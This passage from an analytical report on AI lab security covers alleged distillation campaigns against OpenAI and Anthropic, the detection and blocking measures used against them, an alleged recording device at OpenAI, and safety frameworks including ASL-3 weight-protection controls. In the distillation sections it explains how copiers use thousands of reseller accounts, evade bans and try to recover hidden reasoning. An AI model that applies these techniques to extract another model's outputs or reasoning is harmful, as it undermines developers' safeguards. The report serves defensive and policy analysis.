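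Later that month xAI sued OpenAI too, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain xAI's source code and knowledge of how to build data centres quickly. OpenAI denied this and said it had no interest in other laboratories' secrets. In February 2026 Lin dismissed the complaint. She found that xAI hadn't alleged facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged former xAI employees to steal anything, or that they had used stolen secrets once they worked at OpenAI. She allowed xAI to file a revised complaint, and the ruling didn't affect the separate claims against Li.

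If xAI's allegations against Li are true, he took files much as Ding did, by copying ones his job allowed him to open. The main difference is where the files might have gone. OpenAI has the chips, data and engineers to use a rival's training method within weeks, while Ding would have had to find investors and build a company first. A California court can give orders to OpenAI and examine its records, but it has no such power over a start-up in Shanghai, and the US government had to resort to sanctions.

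California doesn't enforce agreements that forbid engineers to join a competitor. A developer there can't keep its staff from leaving with what they remember, so it has to concentrate on protecting its files. A new employee who brings stolen code can expose the hiring company to a lawsuit. The company can reduce that risk by having new staff confirm that they have kept nothing from their last job, and by checking where unfamiliar code came from. These precautions also make stolen files less useful.

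### Whether rivals reacted

The first indictment of Ding described the copying into Apple Notes, the PDFs and the borrowed badge, so from March 2024 rivals had the details they needed to test their own systems against the same methods. No rival is known to have said that it did.

OpenAI's reported screening is the closest thing to a reaction, though the evidence for it comes from unnamed people. Screening helps a company decide whom to trust, whereas the weakness at Google was what a trusted employee could do with a document.

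| Question | Google, March 2024 | xAI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Did rivals know, and from when? | Yes, from 6 March 2024, with details of the method | Yes, from late August 2025, though only from xAI's allegations |
| Did a rival change a control afterwards? | Reportedly: OpenAI had tightened staff screening by June 2024 | None known to be a response |
| Does the change address the route? | Partly: screening may reveal a second job, but doesn't stop a trusted employee from copying files | No known change to judge |
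| Was the change already under way? | Possibly: official warnings about espionage had been growing for two years | No known change to judge |
| Does another cause explain it as well? | Yes: the warnings from Washington, which the summaries of the report cite instead of the Ding case | No known change to judge |

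## Copying through model outputs and OpenAI's 2025 clampdown

Linwei Ding needed a job at Google to copy its files, but a competitor can distil a model using anywhere from one customer account to several thousand, because it needs only the text that the developer already sells.

### How distillation works

The company doing the copying starts with its own language model, called the student. It sends many questions and tasks to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It then discards the poor answers and trains the student on the rest.

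In that training, the student reads a question and the first part of the teacher's answer, then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token the teacher wrote, its penalty is −ln p, which is about 2.3 for a probability of 10 percent and about 0.7 for 50 percent. The computer adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty over millions of tokens. The student gradually learns to answer as the teacher would, even on new questions.

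A student model learns more from a teacher model's answers when they include step-by-step reasoning than when they give only conclusions. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested this on coding and defensive security tasks and found that students trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore hide or summarise much of their models' reasoning. A competitor can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers, then reward the good ones in further training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the company caught accounts using its model Claude for this.

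Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, which is uncontroversial. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* cites Stanford's Alpaca as an early example of distilling someone else's model. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model.

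Unlike someone who steals weights, a distiller gets only an imitation of the original model, which works best on whatever the distiller asked about. The distiller also needs a decent model to start from, as well as chips and engineers. The developer can see the questions arriving and may be able to close the accounts before the distiller has collected enough answers. But it can't use the controls that protect a weights file, such as a limit on outgoing data, because its business is sending out data.

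### What OpenAI alleged about DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled some of the best American ones. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly using outputs from OpenAI's models to build R1. OpenAI and Microsoft investigated the matter that month, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, publicly backed the accusation, as Wildeford noted in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. OpenAI didn't publish its evidence.

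OpenAI gave more detail a year later, in a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026. The memo said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, including third-party services that hid where requests came from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from US models for distillation, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. If this is accurate, DeepSeek was deliberately distilling American models. It doesn't establish how much of R1 came from OpenAI, which would require comparing OpenAI's logs with DeepSeek's training data.

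The US government went further in September 2026. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), a joint advisory, said that DeepSeek had distilled US models since at least late 2024 to train R1 and V3. But its list of the models DeepSeek used includes Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, which all came out after January 2025, so DeepSeek can't have used them for the original R1. The agencies may have meant later updates, since DeepSeek kept revising both models, but in that case most of the list is irrelevant to OpenAI's first accusation.

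DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's claims by July 2025, and it didn't immediately respond to Reuters about the memo in 2026. When Nature published a paper on R1 in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text generated by OpenAI's models. Yusuf Mahmood pointed out in testimony to Congress that DeepSeek had itself described using external data to improve R1, but such data could come from many places.

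SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) called OpenAI's complaint an "ironic twist" because OpenAI had trained its own models on vast amounts of other people's work, much of it without direct permission.

### The measures of July 2025

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had overhauled its security. Under a policy called "information tenting", employees could work on or discuss a project only if the company had cleared them for it. Staff scanned their fingerprints to enter sensitive areas. OpenAI isolated some systems from outside networks, and the rest could not connect to the internet without explicit approval. It also tightened entry to its data centres, vetted staff more closely and hired more security specialists.

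Tenting slowed some work. One person told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing". OpenAI later began giving people access to the particular parts they needed.

OpenAI said the overhaul was part of a broader investment in security and not a response to any one incident, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. But people close to the company told the newspaper that the work had begun in 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released its model. One of them, close to the security team, said the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous", as quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*.

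Both accounts could be true, and the dates support an early start. The best-known project under tenting was the o1 model, which OpenAI released in September 2024, four months before R1. Paul Nakasone joined the board in June 2024, and Dane Stuckey, the new head of information security, arrived that October, so DeepSeek can't have caused any of these changes. The press summaries don't date the fingerprint scanners or the ban on unapproved internet connections, so those are the measures most likely to have come after R1, when the tightening sped up.

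### Why the remedy doesn't match the accusation

If DeepSeek did what OpenAI alleged, it did so by querying OpenAI's models through the same service as other users, so most of the new controls would not have prevented it.

| Measure | What it helps prevent | Effect on distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Information tenting | Employees, or hackers using their accounts, learning about other teams' projects | None |
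| Fingerprint scans | People entering rooms where they have no business | None |
| Isolated systems and no internet access by default | Someone copying weights out over the network | None |
| Stricter data-centre entry | Theft of hardware or tampering with it | None |
| Staff vetting and more security specialists | Theft by insiders; break-ins | Indirect, if the new staff also look for suspicious customers |
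| Safeguards against distillation, not described | Customers collecting answers to train a competing model | Direct |

The last row is the exception. OODA Loop mentions that OpenAI also added protections against distillation but doesn't explain what they were. One was probably the identity check OpenAI introduced in April 2025, which required organisations to provide government-issued identification before using some of its most advanced models through the API.

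DeepSeek's alleged conduct therefore had more to do with how valuable OpenAI's secrets had become to a competitor than with OpenAI's offices or data centres, where it exposed no weakness. With R1, DeepSeek showed that at least one Chinese company had enough chips, data and skilled engineers to compete with OpenAI within months. Even if DeepSeek had never queried OpenAI's models, a leaked design document would be far more damaging in its hands than in those of Ding's three-person start-up.

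In the Gordon-Loeb model, doubling the loss from a theft raises the optimal amount of security spending by as much as doubling the risk of theft does. So a company that had just watched a foreign rival catch up could reasonably tighten its security, even though nobody had broken in.

The episode may also have made existing plans easier to carry out. Security teams often struggle to persuade researchers to accept measures that slow their work, and R1 gave OpenAI's team a strong example to cite. On the available evidence, DeepSeek's release mostly raised OpenAI's estimate of the threat and sped up a programme already under way, so the overhaul was not simply a response to distillation.

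### Detecting and blocking distillation

To stop distillation, developers have to identify the customers doing it. A request for a data analysis with complete reasoning is ordinary, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Request volume alone is an unreliable sign of copying. At the peak of one campaign, more than 3,500 accounts sent Claude nearly 3 million requests a day. Each account averaged roughly 850, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, which few human customers could manage. By contrast, Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that a July 2026 campaign against OpenAI involved 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users over two days, an average of four each, which looks like normal use. OpenAI could find those accounts only by recognising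 that their prompts followed the same pattern.

Banning accounts has a limited effect. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories reach it through resellers that open accounts in bulk. One such network ran more than 20,000 at once. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against all of them together. It has also tightened checks on educational, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters used most, and it can require users to prove their identity if it suspects resale or access from a prohibited country.

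Another approach is to make the answers less useful for training. Anthropic said in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* that Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds. OpenAI described its own defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation* that November. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to recover hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. However, the tests cover only the attacks that OpenAI thought of, and a distiller can try many and repeat whichever one works.

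Measures against copying can also hurt honest customers. O'Shei objects that these customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong, ideally before it does damage such as deleting important data. The three US agencies also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why.

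### The figures companies published in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic became the first of the companies to publish detailed counts. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges, from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. In June, Anthropic warned US senators about a larger campaign by Alibaba's Qwen laboratory (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, it reported much higher numbers.

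| Source of the count | Accused company | Period | Exchanges or prompts | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | About 24,000 across all three companies |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Included above |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | Included above |
| Constantin, June | Alibaba | April to June 2026 | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 |
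| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Not given for the whole period |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | Not given for the whole period |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
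| Johnson, September | Moonshot AI, for a "core cluster" | 24 and 25 July 2026 | 16,000 | 4,000, rising to 15,000 users by 28 July |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. An exchange also isn't necessarily a training example. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented its answers as their own models' work, and saved at least some of those answers for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. The totals are still worrying because Anthropic's own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

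All of these counts come from the companies making the accusations. Anthropic gave some evidence for its attributions, including internet addresses, shared payment methods and account details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI published no technical evidence linking the July campaign to Moonshot and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons.

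Both companies also had something to gain. Anthropic used its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime. Three months after the article, Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of Claude's conversations. Distillation is common, as Tian said, but that does not justify opening thousands of accounts under false identities.

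### Cooperation between rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have cooperated more openly against distillation than against any other kind of loss. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that they were sharing information to detect it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Under an earlier agreement, Forum members already told one another about weaknesses in their models and ways of getting past safeguards. Only member companies receive this information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

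Sharing helps because distillers use several companies' models at once, and each company sees only its own part. Anthropic said partners who had noticed the same people on their platforms helped it confirm some of its attributions. After the July 2026 campaign, OpenAI told the Forum about the flaw the distillers had used, which it said other companies' models also had. But competitors have to be careful about antitrust law when they exchange information, and The Slop's *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft* relays a report that the companies were unsure how much they could legally share.

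Developers also have a selfish reason to keep up with one another's defences, because a developer that does nothing may attract the distillers its rivals have turned away. Anthropic watched Zhipu try to copy the hacking abilities of its Fable model, give up because of the safeguards, and move to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Zhipu's staff chose those two because they judged them less well protected. Farrow and Szanton's extension of the Gordon-Loeb model includes this shift to easier targets.

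DeepSeek's release probably led other American developers to act. According to the trade association ASIS International, a congressional committee found that US laboratories tightened their access controls after the release, though Chinese users still got in through resellers. But Anthropic and Google soon had evidence from their own services. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, according to TechInformed, and Anthropic cited attacks on Claude to explain its new checks. By 2026 both companies were responding to attacks on their own services, so it is hard to tell how much they had learned from OpenAI's experience a year earlier.

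| Question | DeepSeek's alleged distillation, January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Did rivals know, and from when? | Yes, from late January 2025, though OpenAI gave little detail until February 2026 |
| Did a rival change a control afterwards? | Yes: US developers reportedly tightened access after DeepSeek's release, and by February 2026 Anthropic had strengthened account checks and detection |
| Does the change address the route? | Yes, unlike most of OpenAI's own measures of 2025, though resellers still get around it |
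| Was the change already under way? | Partly: Anthropic already restricted access from China, but when it began work on the newer checks is unknown |
| Does another cause explain it as well? | Yes: distillers were also copying the rivals' own models |

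## The recording device at OpenAI and office security at its rivals

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in one of the company's executive conference rooms. The earlier losses involved files, written messages or text produced by models, while this case concerns spoken conversations. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and no court has decided whether the accusation is true.

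### What prosecutors allege

Alfozan, 35, is a Saudi national who has lived in the United States since 2011, when he came to study computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He worked at Meta for five years, founded a start-up and joined OpenAI in July 2025, according to Forlini (2026), in *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*. In 2025 he also became a partner at RAED Ventures, a Saudi venture capital firm.

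OpenAI's security team found the recorder on 30 September during a routine sweep. Somebody had covered it with toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port behind a television to hide it. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there since about 28 September. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan nearby about six times that month, although he was not authorised to enter.

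OpenAI then put a camera in the room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that, according to the FBI, the camera recorded Alfozan entering on 5 October and checking behind the television. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes him as planting the device that day, but OpenAI had found it five days earlier.

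Also on 5 October, security staff searched a bag that Alfozan had left in a printer room. They found his wallet and a second encrypted recorder, which they removed. He later collected the bag from lost property and reported a credit card, about $500 and two AirPods missing, but didn't mention the recorder, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room*.

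The complaint also describes more than a month of planning. Someone using an account linked to Alfozan's wife asked a chatbot how to build a recorder that would run continuously, allow live listening and encrypt its memory card. Some of the questions included the device's unique hardware address. Prosecutors say Alfozan also used a tool at work to look up OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars.

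OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said it was designed to evade detection. TechSpot identified it as a thumb-sized circuit board that sells for $13.99. Both descriptions may be fair, since free software can add encryption to a cheap board, but almost anyone could afford to try the same thing.

### The charge and the state of the case

Alfozan faces one charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. The charge carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report based on The Wall Street Journal.

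Prosecutors haven't charged Alfozan with stealing trade secrets, economic espionage or acting as a foreign agent. William Pernik, a lawyer for Alfozan, pointed out to Forlini that the charge came under "a general federal recording statute". But the FBI's director, Kash Patel, said the recorder was meant to capture communications about OpenAI's "super intelligence technology", and the US attorney, Craig Missakian, spoke of people "who seek to steal our technology".

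Another of Alfozan's lawyers, David Rizk, wrote in a November motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that Rizk seemed to assume, without support, that their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

Prosecutors allege extensive contact with Saudi officials. They say a member of the royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan to an AI venture in the kingdom, and that he answered that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his shares had vested. His lawyers say he had booked one-way flights to Saudi Arabia more than two weeks before the alleged installation so that the family could spend his paternity leave there. They told the court that he planned to come back and had a US citizenship interview scheduled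 for November, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026).

An engineer can discuss a job abroad without spying for anyone. In the Ding case, for example, the judge threw out the espionage convictions even though Ding had plainly wanted business from the Chinese state.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail on 19 October, finding a "significant" risk that he wouldn't return to court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his bond, whatever the amount, which Tse likened to a blank check.

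On 24 November Tse changed course and granted Alfozan release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan had to put up $500,000 himself, and three longtime friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

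The next day, prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail, and the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December. His lawyer said he had followed all the conditions of his release.

### What the recordings may contain

In October OpenAI couldn't read the encrypted card. The company said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence that he had leaked anything.

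Prosecutors gave a more serious account in late November, saying investigators had found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, many of which might contain trade secrets. Alfozan also had AI-generated transcripts of some of the recordings, which he had sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The subjects included customers, AI safety and a briefing for a foreign government, according to Techkoll's *Åklagare* (2026), a Swedish summary of reports by The New York Times and Bloomberg.

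Prosecutors also say that Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential files, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's October statement, which covered only weights, code and customer data, because the files may have been other kinds of confidential documents.

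The recorder behind the television had been there for only about two days, so it probably didn't capture dozens of meetings. If prosecutors are right about the number, Alfozan probably made many of the recordings earlier or with other equipment, and OpenAI's sweep came too late to prevent them. Prosecutors haven't said why he wanted the recordings, and it is unknown whether anyone else heard them.

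### Why a recorder gets around other controls

Access lists, transfer monitoring and limits on outgoing data protect files, but they don't stop someone from recording a conversation. A hidden recorder stores the conversation on a memory card that the company doesn't control, and the thief can carry the card out in a pocket.

The card doesn't need much capacity. Clear, uncompressed speech takes up about 32,000 bytes per second, or 115 megabytes an hour, so a 32-gigabyte card can hold about 278 hours, nearly seven 40-hour weeks. A transcript of an hour's talk is far smaller, at perhaps 9,000 words, or about 54 kilobytes. The text of 50 one-hour meetings comes to less than 3 megabytes, which a cap on outgoing data wouldn't stop.

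The thief may not need to retrieve the card, because a small board of this kind can create its own Wi-Fi network. Someone in a nearby room could then listen live without using the company's network. The chatbot questions in the complaint covered both Wi-Fi and live listening, though prosecutors haven't publicly established that anyone listened that way.

A recorder in an executive meeting room also undermines OpenAI's information tenting, because it could collect information that the company had divided among hundreds of employees. OpenAI can keep an engineer on one project from learning about the others, but its leaders have to discuss all of them. The US Department of Justice said the subjects of meetings in this room included proprietary research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments.

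To prevent this, a company has to lock the room, ban phones and search for hidden devices. A recorder that only saves to a card gives off little or no radio signal, so a radio scan can miss it. Other detectors can find electronics that are switched off, but they also react to a television, so somebody has to look behind the screen.

Frequent searches limit how long a device can run. If a company searches a room every seven days and a thief plants a recorder at a random moment, the device stays in place for an average of three and a half days. OpenAI found the device behind the television after about two days, so the sweep worked reasonably well, at least against that device.

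OpenAI had installed fingerprint scanners at sensitive areas by July 2025, but if prosecutors are right, Alfozan still got into a room that was off limits to him. Either the room had no scanner or the scanner didn't keep him out.

If Alfozan made the alleged Dropbox uploads from a work computer, transfer monitoring might have caught them. The photographs would have been much harder to detect, because photographing a screen with a phone doesn't send anything through the company's systems.

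### What the companies were reported doing that autumn

In the two months after the arrest, The Wall Street Journal reported on warnings to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Warnings take little effort and can go out within a day, so an arrest could easily prompt them. They may help if employees start reporting odd behaviour, but they don't restrict access to offices or remove recording devices.

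The Financial Times published a longer account of office security on 24 November, six weeks after the complaint became public. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relayed its main findings, which came from a person familiar with each company's plans. OpenAI had hired from the CIA, installed turnstiles and closed off parts of its offices as "tented spaces". It also kept private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules.

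Anthropic had recruited people from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, watching its own staff. It told the newspaper that it vetted personnel strictly, controlled their access and monitored for insider risks. Meta had put its Superintelligence Lab in a building in Menlo Park, California, that other employees couldn't enter. Even senior vice-presidents needed approval to visit.

OpenAI and Anthropic took some of these steps before the arrest, so the dates don't support the idea that the industry was reacting to a spy scare. OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security in August 2025. Anthropic set up its national security advisory council the same year, with members including Roy Blunt, a former senator, and David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA.

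| Measure | Company | When it began | Old, new or undated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine sweeps for hidden devices | OpenAI | Before 30 September 2026 | Old; one of them found the recorder |
| Camera in the conference room | OpenAI | Between 30 September and 5 October 2026 | New, and a direct response |
| Mahairas as head of corporate security | OpenAI | August 2025 | Old |
| Tented spaces | OpenAI | Unknown, though information tenting was in use by 2024 | Undated, probably old |
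| Turnstiles and separate meeting-room areas | OpenAI | Unknown | Undated |
| Hiring from the CIA | OpenAI | Unknown | Undated |
| National security advisory council | Anthropic | 2025 | Old |
| "Internal risk" staff from intelligence agencies | Anthropic | Unknown | Undated |
| Vetting, access controls and insider monitoring | Anthropic | Unknown | Undated |
| Closed building for the Superintelligence Lab | Meta | Unknown | Undated |
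| Warnings to staff | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Reported in autumn 2026 | Newly reported, but not clearly a response to the arrest |

The camera, which the victim installed, is the only measure in the table that clearly followed the discovery of the recorder. The undated measures at Anthropic and Meta are probably older than the case, because six weeks is very little time to recruit former intelligence officers and usually too little to move a large research group into its own building.

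The measures also differ in how well they would have worked against a recorder. Meta's closed building keeps out thousands of employees with no business there, but a member of the laboratory could still hide a device inside. Anthropic's internal risk staff might do better. An analyst who noticed an engineer looking up executives' meeting rooms and then appearing near one of them six times in a month would have had good reason to ask questions. To notice this, the analyst would need camera footage, the engineer's search records, and permission to connect the two. Many employees would reasonably dislike that much monitoring.

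### Anthropic's warning about fake applicants

Before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had been, and expected to keep being, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". According to Constantin, the company also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure employees after they joined.

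Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose their main risks, and their lawyers tend to list as many as possible. A warning that something might happen is therefore weak evidence that it has. But Anthropic was describing its own experience when it wrote that people had already tried this. Two years earlier, RAND had listed planting a spy among job applicants as a way to steal weights.

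The new filing doesn't establish that Anthropic changed how it checks applicants, or that the OpenAI case had anything to do with the warning. Identity checks wouldn't have stopped Alfozan, because OpenAI hired him under his own name, with a real degree and a long career at well-known companies. If the allegations are true, the danger was what he did after he joined, which is closer to Anthropic's worry about pressure on existing staff. That comparison is also uncertain, since prosecutors haven't established that anyone pressured him to record meetings.

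### Whether rivals reacted

The complaint became public on 13 October, 13 days after OpenAI found the recorder, and OpenAI confirmed the same day that it was the company involved. The complaint described the hiding place, the chatbot questions and the searches for meeting rooms, so rivals could learn far more from it than from the news of the forum breach.

Any company could have searched behind its televisions that afternoon and then restricted who can see executives' calendars, at little expense. Outsiders would be unlikely to hear about either step. The lack of a known reaction is therefore weaker evidence of inaction than it would be if the remedy were something as visible as a new data centre.

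Other events also pushed companies to tighten security. The Financial Times included the recorder in a broader account of state espionage, alongside a Russian charged with stalking employees of the software company Palantir and an affair involving the chip maker Nvidia. In April, US senators had asked leading developers how they vetted and monitored staff with privileged access.

| Question | OpenAI's recording device, October 2026 |
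|---|---|
| Did rivals know, and from when? | Yes, from 13 October 2026, with details of the alleged method |
| Did a rival change a control afterwards? | None known: the reported measures at Anthropic and Meta either predate the case or have no known start date |
| Does the change address the route? | No dated change to judge; watching staff and closing buildings would help somewhat, while checking applicants' identities would not |
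| Was the change already under way? | Yes at Anthropic, whose advisory council dates from 2025; unknown for its internal risk staff and for Meta's building |
| Does another cause explain it as well? | Yes: other suspected espionage cases and questions from US senators |

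## Company policies, laws and more capable models as causes of tighter security

Whenever a lab tightened its security after a leak or theft at a rival, it also had other reasons to do so. Developers had made promises to governments, legislators were writing new laws, and models were becoming more capable, which made their theft more dangerous. Dated documents record all three, so their timing can be compared with that of the leaks and thefts.

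### Promises made in 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023, less than five months after the LLaMA leak, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to the eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the third, they promised to give access to model weights only to people whose jobs required it, to set up a strong programme for detecting insider threats, and to keep the weights in a suitably secure environment.

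The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any released by then, including GPT-4. They would not have covered LLaMA or the Mistral model that leaked six months after the commitments, because both were weaker than GPT-4, even though the commitments sound like a response to the LLaMA leak.

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) appeared four days later, on the day Dario Amodei testified to the Senate. Its main recommendation was two-party control, in which an engineer must give a colleague a business reason and get their approval, and then has access only for a limited time. Anthropic said it was already introducing this. It also suggested that governments buy only from AI companies that follow secure software standards, which would let a customer trace a model back to its developer. Anthropic cited the models' growing abilities and their importance to national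 security as the reason for its recommendations.

The third promise came at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen organisations, including Mistral, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the UK government had added more organisations by February 2025. By the time of the summit, Mistral's model had leaked and US prosecutors had charged Linwei Ding. Yet the companies' promise to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights used the same words as the White House text.

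None of the three documents mentions a leak. The omission from the two lists of commitments is weak evidence, because Meta signed both and was unlikely to sign a text that dwelt on its own mistake. OpenAI also knew about the breach of its forum when it signed the first list, but the other companies probably didn't.

The Seoul text had a clearer effect on timing. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before a summit in France, which took place in February 2025. That month Meta and xAI published their first frameworks, xAI's as a draft, and Google DeepMind updated its own. The American companies had accepted the deadline nine months earlier, so the timing alone isn't evidence that they were reacting to DeepSeek's R1, which was released a few weeks before the frameworks.

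### How safety frameworks trigger security

A safety framework is a set of if-then rules. The company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and decides in advance which protections such a model needs. It then tests each new model. If the model has the ability, or the company can't rule that out, the company must add the protections or hold the model back.

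OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI won't release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Safeguards at that stage matter because a thief can take a model that the company never meant to sell.

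Under rules like these, a company tightens its security when its models improve, whether or not anyone has stolen from a rival. The best-documented example is Anthropic's move to what it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

### What set off Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 protections for any model that could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, fell well short of that threshold but did somewhat better than earlier models on tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next leading model even if it hadn't yet established that they were necessary.

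That model was Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it was clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside experts who tried to misuse it said it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it turned on the protections as a precaution and said it might turn them off if further testing showed that the model didn't need them.

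The company added more than 100 security controls and described four in some detail:

- Limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights.
- Two-party control for anyone who needs the weights, with a physical key for logging in.
- A list of approved programs, so that other software won't run on company computers.
- Extra review of changes to the most sensitive code.

Anthropic called the first of these experimental and its own version preliminary. The aim is to make copying the weights so slow that somebody notices before it finishes. In an invented example, a thief has shrunk a model to 250 gigabytes and can move 10 gigabytes a day without breaking the limit, so the copying takes 25 days. If the security team has a 5 percent chance of noticing each day, the thief finishes undetected with probability 0.95²⁵, or about 28 percent. Halving the limit doubles the time and cuts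 the probability to about 8 percent. With no limit, the thief might finish in an afternoon. The example shows why a limit and good monitoring are worth much more together than separately.

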